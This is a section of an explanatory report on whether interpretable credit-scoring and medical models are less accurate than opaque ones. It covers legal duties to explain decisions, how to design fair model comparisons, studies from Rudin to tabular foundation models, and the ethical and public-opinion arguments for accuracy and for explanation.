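| Colorado, August 2026 draft rules | As above | Accurate, specific principal reasons | Fixed | Trade secrets | Superseded; check the final rules |
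| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | How the system processed the data, its output and its use | On request | Trade secrets; security and fraud; most bank loan data | From 1 January 2027 |
| Britain, UK GDPR as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; the logic involved | The logic only on request | Listed exemptions, such as detecting crime | In force since February 2026 |
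| Canada, federal directive | Automated administrative decision by a federal department | The system's role, data and criteria, and the principal factors | Fixed at the top two impact levels; on request at the second | National security | In force |
| Quebec privacy law | Exclusively automated decision | The data, reasons and principal factors | On request | None for complexity | In force since September 2023 |
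| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | The result, main criteria and training data | Qualified by feasibility | What is not technically feasible | In force since January 2026; fines deferred |
| South Korea, credit information law | Automated credit assessment | The result, main criteria and information used | On request | None for complexity | In force |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect | Not specified | On request | None in Article 24 | In force since November 2021 |

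## Measuring whether an explainable model is less accurate

Lenders that must give reasons for their decisions may complain that the requirement forces them to use less accurate models. A lender can check this on its own records. It builds the best interpretable model and the best opaque model it can, then compares how accurately they predict outcomes for applicants whose records it did not use to build either model. The result depends heavily on how the comparison is set up, and a careless comparison can easily favour the model the lender already wanted.

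### Fixing the task and the cost of each error

The lender should start by writing down what it wants to predict, such as whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years, and what it knows about an applicant on the day it decides. It also has to specify how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that approving someone who defaults costs ten times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Out of 10,000 applicants, the scorecard approves 420 defaulters and refuses 2,420 good payers, so its mistakes cost 420 × 10 + 2,420 = 6,620 units. The ensemble's mistakes cost 392 × 10 + 2,392 = 6,312 units. The scorecard's mistakes therefore cost 4.9% more, which is more informative for the lender than an AUC gap of 0.02.

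The lender should set these costs before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several measures and report the one on which its preferred model scores best.

A common mistake is to use an accuracy measure that ignores the decision. AUC measures how well a model ranks all applicants, but the lender only needs to know who belongs among the 7,000 safest, and two models with the same AUC can differ at that cut-off. AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The opaque model TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, but it underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. Logistic regression, a simple and long-established method, had an average bias of only 0.08 points.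 Such a bias hardly matters if the lender only ranks applicants, but it matters a lot if the lender uses the predictions to set interest rates. Lenders can correct the bias afterwards if they have measured it.

### Building strong models of both kinds

Many comparisons are flawed because they use a weak interpretable model. Breiman's comparison had this flaw, and a lender would repeat it by comparing a new ensemble with a scorecard last updated ten years ago. The lender should try at least three kinds of interpretable model.

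Scorecards and sparse trees are both short enough to read in full. Older methods for growing trees add one question at a time and don't go back to look for a better combination. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such a method might use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer methods search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

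The model's size could be the number of rules or the number of lines in a scorecard. If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. This search is a much harder computing problem, but a modern computer can solve it in minutes for many datasets.

The third kind is the generalised additive model, or GAM. For the lender it might look like this:

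log-odds of default = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(income) + f₃(months in job) + …

Each f is a curve that the lender can plot and read. In a plain logistic regression, each f is a straight line, so the log-odds must rise or fall at a constant rate with, say, age. Rudin argues that hardly any real risk behaves like this, and that GAMs can therefore predict far better. One popular GAM, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small trees.

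*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that GAMs do badly when the data are full of complicated interactions, because they add up separate effects, although they remain competitive on tabular data and especially on small datasets. They can also be harder to interpret than they look. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that different sets of curves can describe the same model. If debt and income rise together in the lender's data, for example, the model might attribute much the same risk to either one, and the main reason for refusing an applicant could depend on which version the lender happened to fit.

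It is hard to predict which kind of interpretable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for equations did best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as default and repayment, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which method would do best. The lender therefore has to try several. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot show how much less accurate than them these methods are, if at all.

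The lender's opaque candidates should include a random forest and boosted trees, such as XGBoost or CatBoost, which add many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The opaque and explainable models should get the same input data, the same number of attempts to find good settings and the same care from staff. Billa and colleagues, for instance, allowed each method up to 50 attempts per setting. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving through GAMs to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. If most of the improvement comes from replacing straight lines with curves, the lender can get it without an opaque model.

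### Testing on held-out and later data

The lender divides its past cases into three groups. It fits the models on the training group, chooses their settings on the validation group, and measures accuracy once on the test group. If it keeps adjusting a model until the test result improves, it is in effect training on the test group.

Data leakage occurs when information that the lender wouldn't have at the time of a real decision gets into the comparison. A field recording that an account "went to collections" predicts default very well, because staff fill it in after the borrower stops paying. This mistake is easier to spot in a scorecard, where 60 points for going to collections would look odd, than in an ensemble of 100 trees. Leakage can also be subtler, such as when the lender splits two loans to the same household between the training and test data, or uses both sets to decide how to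 scale incomes.

A random split also has the weakness of testing the models on the same period as their training data. The lender will use its model on future applicants, so it should also fit the models on, say, loans from 2021 to 2023 and test them on loans from 2024. This can change how the models rank. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN models, describes a benchmark that tests models on later periods and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Earlier models of this type led on randomly split data but fell behind conventional ones on these harder tests. The latest version still trailed well-tuned neural networks on the harder tests, but matched them once the developer excluded datasets with more than 100,000 rows.

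Lenders only learn whether someone repays if they approve the loan, so their repayment records contain few people whom the old scorecard rated badly. A comparison of two models' accuracy on those records may not hold for the applicants most likely to be refused. A lender could test this by approving a small random sample of those applicants and accepting the losses.

### Reporting the gap with its uncertainty

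Suppose the ensemble beats the scorecard by 0.02 of AUC on the test group. Some of this could be luck, because a different group of applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUCs and r is the correlation between them. With 10,000 test cases, of whom 1,000 defaulted, the standard errors are about 0.0094 and 0.0093. The correlation is high because both models rank the same people and mostly find the same ones risky. If it is 0.9, the standard error of the gap is 0.0042, and the 95% interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.0042, or 0.012 to 0.028. The lender can be fairly confident that the ensemble really is more accurate.

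| Test cases | Defaulters among them | 95% interval for a measured gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 to 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −0.005 to 0.045 |
| 500 | 50 | −0.017 to 0.057 |

With 500 test cases, the lender has shown neither that a gap exists nor that the models are equally good, since the true gap could be nearly three times the measured one. The middle row shows that a large test group doesn't help much if very few people in it defaulted. At its default rate of 10%, the lender would need about 1,700 test cases for a measured gap of 0.02 to give an interval that excluded zero.

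Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison much more precise. If the lender had tested each model on a separate group of 10,000 people, the correlation would be zero and the interval would run from −0.006 to 0.046.

These intervals cover only the variation that comes from which cases are in the test group. A lender should also refit both models on different training samples, because a gap that appears with one sample and vanishes with the next is a poor basis for choosing between them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar approach, with ten runs on each of 49 datasets. TabPFN beat XGBoost by an average of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047).

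Counting how often a model wins doesn't measure how much more accurate it is. In the credit study by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-type models had the highest AUC in 57 of 70 tests, but the best of them had an average AUC only 0.014 higher than CatBoost's (0.764 against 0.750).

### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin's 2018 paper is the best-known attack on the idea that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She calls this conflict a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of debts, incomes and missed payments. She argues that when such data is properly prepared, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler ones. She also objects to DARPA's chart of the trade-off, and questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree method with a 2018 neural network.

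Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. She compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

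This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules therefore matched a model that was secret but may not have been especially powerful.

Her experience with New York's electricity grid is more persuasive. Her team was trying to predict failures from old, messy records, and the algorithms it tested differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the engineers find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit.

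The theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is almost as low as that of the best one. If f* is the best model in a class and ε is a small tolerance, the set contains each model f in the class for which

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants with identical records, and ten of them will default because they later lose their jobs. No model can tell which ten, so even the best model makes mistakes. When much of the variation in outcomes is unpredictable like this, complex models gain little from their extra flexibility, and many quite different models have nearly the same error as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that if this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and simple models can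 closely approximate complex ones, the set will contain simple models too.

The theory gives the lender a reason to look for a better scorecard but doesn't guarantee that it will find one, since a model can exist and still be hard to find. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple, accurate model may well exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition dataset for which the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate, though researchers later found some that were.

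Rudin suggested two rules to put her argument into practice. The stronger would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would force vendors to compare the two, and a vendor that used a weak interpretable model for the comparison would risk someone else publishing a better one.

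### Where the argument fails

The argument is much weaker for images and text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer involves little randomness and a more complex model can keep improving. Rudin agrees that huge neural networks dominate these tasks. Some researchers have built image models that explain their output through comparisons with earlier cases, apparently without losing accuracy, but a points table is unlikely to work for interpreting a stroke patient's scan.

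Weak features cause a similar problem. A scorecard can use "missed a payment in the past year" because someone has already turned raw records into a meaningful feature. If the lender had only a list of 5,000 card transactions per applicant, no single transaction would mean much, and a neural network might find patterns that a scorecard could not express. The lender could try to construct better features first, but this takes time and expertise and may not work.

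The argument can also fail on ordinary tabular data if the risk depends on complicated combinations of inputs. The lender would then still find an accuracy gap after trying strong GAMs and sparse trees.

### What studies before 2025 found

The older evidence mostly supports Rudin's view for tabular data. *General Pitfalls* cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter. The lender's scorecard is 0.22 better than guessing and its ensemble is 0.24 better, so the scorecard has about 92% of the ensemble's advantage, but it approves 28 more people who will default than the ensemble does.

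*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using data on about 14,000 patients. A generalized additive model (GAM) that included some pairs of interacting features had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The best interpretable model was therefore at least as accurate as the random forest, which is opaque.

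The pneumonia study is better known for a mistake that doctors could see in the GAM and correct. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had treated them as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care. The model therefore rated asthma as protective, and a hospital that used its predictions to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the mistake, because the test patients had received the same special care, so rating asthma as protective would have improved a model's score.

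INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison on nearly 100 classification datasets. For almost 70% of them, a simple model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy. This supports the article's claim that there is often no trade-off, but there was one for roughly three datasets in ten. A lender cannot know whether there is a trade-off for its own loan data until it compares both kinds of model on that data.

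Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested a stronger set of interpretable models. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven widely used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned every model, completing 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Twenty datasets are too few to rule out a performance gap on any particular loan book, but the study makes it hard to defend a comparison that leaves out GAMs.

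Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand. They used data from two areas of public policy and tested how well people understood each model, for example by asking them to anticipate its output or identify its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. People did not necessarily understand the supposedly interpretable models any better, and more information about a model sometimes confused them. The lender should therefore ask a few loan officers and applicants to use its scorecard before sacrificing any accuracy for it.

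### Foundation models for tabular data

Opaque models have improved since these studies. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The user supplies past cases with known outcomes and the new cases, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. One such model, TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters.

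TabArena is a benchmark of 51 prediction tasks on which every method gets identical training and test data. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists two interpretable methods, explainable boosting machines and logistic regression, among those TabArena compares. According to Prior Labs, the top ten methods are now all tabular foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models, so none of them is an interpretable model. The ranking doesn't show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on any one task.

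The credit results are more useful to the lender. In one experiment, Baesens and colleagues adjusted the default rate in six large loan datasets. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. TabPFN-3, the best opaque model, led logistic regression, the simple one, by 0.067, more than three times the gap in the lender's example. When only 0.25% defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.718, which was 0.029 ahead of logistic regression at 0.689, and CatBoost was slightly lower at 0.683. In a separate experiment with 750 loans per dataset, TabPFN-3 led logistic regression by 0.027.

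These figures are some evidence against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Loan default is a noisy problem, and they have now made progress on it. But the study did not include any GAMs, optimised trees or modern scorecards, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 0.067 a strong interpretable model would have recovered. It also tested the models on randomly chosen borrowers rather than later ones. A lender could cite the study as a good reason to run its own comparison of TabPFN and an explainable boosting machine.

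Foundation models also create a new kind of leakage. If the developer's training tables included the public dataset later used for testing, the model may already have been trained on the answers. Baesens and colleagues checked for this and found that most of the models had been trained only on artificial data, while two had used real data that overlapped slightly with the test data. This leakage is less likely when a lender tests a model on its own unpublished loans.

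Foundation models do not always perform best either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 outperformed XGBoost on diabetes and heart disease data, but XGBoost scored higher on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). The lender should include both types of model among its opaque candidates.

Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final step of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model was about as accurate as existing models on 55 datasets. In lending, a loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards an applicant's score, but not why the model rated them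 as similar to the applicant, because the earlier steps remain opaque.

### Measuring the gap in money

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measures how much profit an organisation loses by using a rule short enough to say in one sentence. It uses data from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a random selection of 176,961 households. The most profitable three-condition rule Zhang found targeted customers who had spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring, or who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. This rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best opaque model, but 38 cents more per customer than sending the discount to everyone.

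The 7.5% loss was measured under a very strict definition of simplicity. A ten-line scorecard would have allowed finer distinctions between customers, so the retailer might have lost less by using one. Anyone reporting an accuracy gap should always state how simple the interpretable model had to be.

Zhang also compared learning a simple rule directly from the data with building an opaque model first and then finding a simple rule that imitates it. Learning directly was more profitable, both in theory and on the retailer's data. On three medical datasets, however, *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) found that rules often did better when they imitated a neural network than when they came straight from the data, and sometimes outperformed the network itself, particularly on patients with unusual values.

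The results are compatible. If the lender can search all possible rules, it has nothing to gain from imitating another model. Kodavanti and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines rules and may miss the best ones. They suggest that the network helped by smoothing out noise in the data. A lender that cannot search every rule could try both methods and keep whichever rule does better on the test group.

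### Passing only the hard cases to an opaque model

An organisation can let an interpretable model decide the clear cases and pass the rest to an opaque model or a person. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on donated kidneys.

US organisations normally offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted, often because finding a patient who would accept them took too long. An organisation can place a kidney faster by skipping patients, but this is unfair to them. To identify the kidneys for which skipping is justified, the researchers predicted the probability p that one of the first 100 patients would accept the kidney.

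The researchers first set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for skipping patients unnecessarily. If p is the probability that a kidney is not hard to place, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping to the order and 0.5p for departing from it. These are equal when p is 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the normal order if its p is higher than that.

Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, then estimated p for each kidney with a 99% confidence interval. If the whole interval was above or below 2/3, the model recommended an action. Otherwise it abstained. If only one model made a recommendation, or both made the same one, the system followed it. If the models disagreed or both abstained, the system passed the case to XGBoost, which stood in for the expert who might review it in practice.

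The researchers tested the system on 21,574 kidneys and kept kidneys from the same donor in the same group to prevent data leakage. The interpretable rules settled 93.5% of the cases.

| How the system decided | Share of kidneys | Average cost with rules | Average cost with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both interpretable models agreed | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree made a recommendation | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
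| Only the rule set made a recommendation | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Passed to XGBoost | 6.5% | – | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Overall, the system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's, and its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost. About two-thirds of the additional cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one interpretable model made a recommendation. If the system had passed those to XGBoost as well, rules would still have decided 79.4% of cases, and the additional cost would have fallen to about 3%. Breaking down the result by type of case is useful because the overall gap does not show this option.

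The 9.1% gap may overstate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model here. The researchers used a conventional decision tree and did not try a GAM or an optimised tree, either of which might have narrowed the gap. They also mixed kidneys from different years in all their data groups, so the comparison doesn't show how well either approach would perform on future kidneys.

Readable rules can be checked one by one, a benefit that the figures don't measure. The researchers asked an AI agent to compare 113 of the rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Most of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Organisations have found these donors' kidneys hard to place, although recent studies suggest that many of the kidneys work well. This was only a trial of the method, and doctors would have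 to confirm the results. XGBoost learned from the same past decisions, but nobody could have checked its reasoning rule by rule.

The lender could copy this design by letting the scorecard decide applications well above or below 40 points and passing the rest to the ensemble. If it passed on 6.5% of its 10,000 applicants, 650 people would get a decision from a model that nobody can follow. Most would be borderline applicants, just as the hard kidneys were mostly of middling quality, and small errors in their data could change the decision. The lender would owe those it refused an explanation, as it would any other refused applicant, so it would need either a reliable way to explain the ensemble or a loan officer to decide these 650 applications.

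## Deciding whether an accuracy gain justifies a weaker explanation

After a fair comparison, the lender may find that an ensemble is more accurate than any interpretable model it can build. The lender should check the law before weighing that gain against the weaker explanation. If a model can't meet a binding duty to explain, the lender must fix it or drop it, however many defaults it would prevent. The lender can also drop any model that is both less accurate and harder to explain than another. If more than one model remains, choosing between them is an ethical decision.

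For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work in finance, including developers, managers and analysts, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees tended to treat accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anyone considers using it. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding affected whether colleagues would use a system. One developer's opaque credit model helped a bank expand its credit card base by 40%, but business staff could not follow his SHAP charts, so he had to translate them into simple categories by hand.

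Evite and colleagues call this a "trilemma" between accuracy, compliance and explainability. A trilemma usually means that you can have only two of three things, and the interviews don't show that. The interviewees wanted all three, and the study didn't compare any models to see whether that was possible. Compliance also doesn't obviously conflict with explainability, since the law often requires the explanation. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that these professionals treat compliance as a fixed limit on their choices. Even that may not hold everywhere, because most of the interviewees were Europeans, who work under strict rules. The researchers also relied on self-reports and did no statistical analysis of the rankings.

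### The case for accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accuracy, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood, but patients took both because they worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply to this argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quoting London's warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain something in return.

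London also thinks plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. If a treatment can work without an explanation and fail despite a good one, it makes sense to choose treatments by testing them. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because it applies the same standards of evidence to AI as to other medical interventions.

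Doctors and loan officers are often mistaken about their own reasons and make up better ones afterwards, so someone who accepts a loan officer's hunch but rejects an ensemble model because it is opaque may be applying a double standard.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't help a patient if her doctor ignores it. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make even a small mistake, especially if they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore save more patients. This is a good objection to choosing a model by its test score alone. But London wanted trials that compare AI with existing care and measure patients' health, and such trials would show whether doctors were ignoring the system. The two sides mostly disagree about which kind of model to prefer before anyone has run the trials.

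Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, doubt the comparison with drugs. They argue that existing methods for assessing drugs don't fully cover software that makes high-risk decisions in place of clinicians, and that treating its recommendations like human instructions undermines some legal precedents on negligence. A later review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against opaque systems compelling for those that act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

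The comparison with drugs is even weaker for lending. A doctor and her patient both want the patient to recover, but a lender can profit from refusing someone who badly needs a loan. London's argument also depends on a reliable track record, and a lender has none for the people it refuses.

### The case for explanation

One reason to explain a decision is to let people challenge it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this purpose, contestability, from justification and recourse. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all. Recourse helps someone get a better decision next time, while contestability gives them grounds to demand that the organisation revoke the decision it has already made. An applicant refused a loan who learns that she needed 15% less debt has recourse, but she may have no grounds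 for a challenge, because the lender could be right about her debts.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show how little common explanations help with a challenge. In their account, a lender approves an applicant if

p̂(x̃) > τ,

where x̃ is the data the lender holds about her, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance that someone with those data will repay, and τ is the lender's cut-off. Suppose a LIME explanation suggests that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This looks like a mistake, and it probably is one. But the model may be wrong about people who ask for slightly more and right about her, so the lender can admit the flaw and still refuse her.

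Her case is stronger if there is evidence of any of three problems. First, the data x̃ may be wrong. Without the false missed payment, her estimate might rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and pass a cut-off of 0.85. Second, the lender may have left out something decisive, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Third, the estimate p̂ may depend on an arbitrary choice of model. If the lender could have used any of ten equally well-supported models, and five would have led to approval, it is hard to argue that the evidence required a refusal.

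This weakens the case for the scorecard, because the lender can show her the data it holds whichever model it uses. But if it holds 200 entries about her, a list of the main reasons would help her decide which entries to check first. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. She could ask what would have happened without the missed payment, and the lender could rerun her application without it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that no post-hoc explanation can support a genuine challenge, because none has a formal link to the model's reasoning. That seems too strong for this kind of question, since the answer comes from the model itself.

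Explanations can also expose bias, such as when a model marks people down for living in a neighbourhood with many defaults. Defenders of accuracy can reply that comparing results across groups is a better test than reading individual explanations, but these comparisons can miss a badly chosen target. Huang and Grote mention a well-known case in which a health system used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. A model can predict costs very accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. An explanation sent to one patient probably wouldn't reveal this either. The argument from bias is therefore mainly a reason to give auditors a model they can read.

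Respect for the person is a reason to explain even a correct decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in planning their lives and speaking up for themselves, which they can't do if they don't know the rules. Critics object that institutions seldom explain human decisions this thoroughly. The objection has some force for job applications, where a rejected candidate may hear nothing, but less for American loans, where lenders must give reasons for human decisions too.

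Finally, an explanation can show that a model is about to fail, as when doctors saw that the pneumonia model rated asthma as protective. London reasonably replies that the model was right about asthma patients under the care they usually received, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. An organisation should therefore use a model only for the task it was tested on. But somebody has to notice that the task has changed, and in this case people noticed by reading the model. Other safeguards, such as software that flags unfamiliar cases, may catch some failures more efficiently.

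### Weighing the lender's two models

Suppose no binding rule settles the lender's choice between the scorecard and the ensemble. For every 10,000 applicants, using the ensemble leads to 28 fewer bad loans and 28 fewer refusals of people who would have repaid. The scorecard's reasons are always correct, but the ensemble's letters give the wrong main reason to 5% of the 3,000 people refused, or 150 people. If these errors are spread evenly among the people refused, about 120 of the 150 would have repaid.

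It would be a mistake to compare 56 better decisions with 150 bad letters directly, because the harms differ in size. Let D be the harm of a bad loan, G the harm of refusing a good payer, and M the harm of misinforming someone. The ensemble is the better choice if

28D + 28G > 150M.

As before, a default costs the lender 10 units and losing a good customer costs it 1. Suppose a wrongful refusal also does the applicant 4 units of harm. The harm from giving her a wrong reason depends on what she does with it. If she ignores it, the harm might be 0.5 units. If she spends a year fixing the wrong problem and the lender refuses her again, the harm could be 4 units, as much as the original refusal.

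| Whose harm counts | D | G | M | Ensemble's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 10 | 1 | 0 | +308 |
| Applicants', if a wrong reason does little harm | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | +37 |
| Applicants', if a wrong reason does serious harm | 0 | 4 | 4 | −488 |
| Both, if a wrong reason does little harm | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | +345 |
| Both, if a wrong reason does serious harm | 10 | 5 | 4 | −180 |

A lender that counts only its own costs will always choose the ensemble, because a false letter costs it nothing unless someone complains or sues. For applicants, the ensemble is better only if being misinformed is less than about a fifth as bad as being wrongly refused. The table leaves out any harm a default does to the borrower. If avoiding a default were also worth 4 units to the borrower, the applicants' gain would double to 224, still far below 600.

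If only one in five people act on the letter, and the others come to no harm, the serious harm falls from 600 to 120. That is slightly more than the applicants' gain of 112 and well below the combined gain of 420. The lender can also reduce the number of false letters. If every wrong reason does serious harm, the ensemble becomes the better choice once the error rate falls below 3.5% when both sides' harms count, or below 1% when only applicants' harms count. The size of the business doesn't affect the comparison, because a lender with a million applicants would have a hundred times as many better decisions and false letters.

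These totals don't show who gains and who loses. The lender gets most of the benefit, although it might pass some on through lower interest rates. The 28 additional good payers are also a net figure. The ensemble might approve 328 good payers whom the scorecard would have refused, and refuse 300 whom the scorecard would have approved. Those 300 would lose a loan because the lender changed models, and some of them would also get a false reason for the refusal.

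One could also reject this kind of calculation. If the lender owes each applicant a true reason as a matter of respect, lending to somebody else doesn't make up for giving her a false one. On this view, sending a false reason is worse than admitting that the lender doesn't know the reason, because she can waste a year acting on a false one. The lender could still use the ensemble instead of the scorecard if it can explain the ensemble truthfully, but it couldn't send letters that it knows are wrong 5% of the time.

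The stroke patient's case is easier because she goes without an explanation but also benefits from the greater accuracy, while the misinformed loan applicant gets nothing in return. A more accurate reading of the patient's scan may save her life, so she could reasonably accept having no explanation.

### What the public prefers

In February 2019, 36 members of the public spent five days considering this conflict in two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then chose between three systems in each of four situations (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). They voted as follows.

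| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, the jurors doubted that there was always one best candidate, and thought accuracy would help recruitment companies more than applicants. They also wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. For similar reasons, a jury like this might want explanations for loan decisions too, but these juries did not consider lending.

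The votes depend partly on how the organisers set up the choice. They picked accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, which did not necessarily match real systems. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. In the recruitment case, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option, but the Manchester jury split evenly between all three.

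*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in Britain and the United States. When asked about explainability alone, people rated it more than moderately important, and they rated it higher when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between explainability and accuracy, they preferred accuracy on average. High stakes and scarcity strengthened this preference, although both effects were extremely small in the largest study, which had 1,344 American participants.

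A common rule of thumb is to put explainability first when a wrong decision could do great harm, as Hamilton Mann advises leaders in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Nussberger and colleagues worry that the public does the opposite and is most willing to give up explanations where an unexpected failure would do the most damage.

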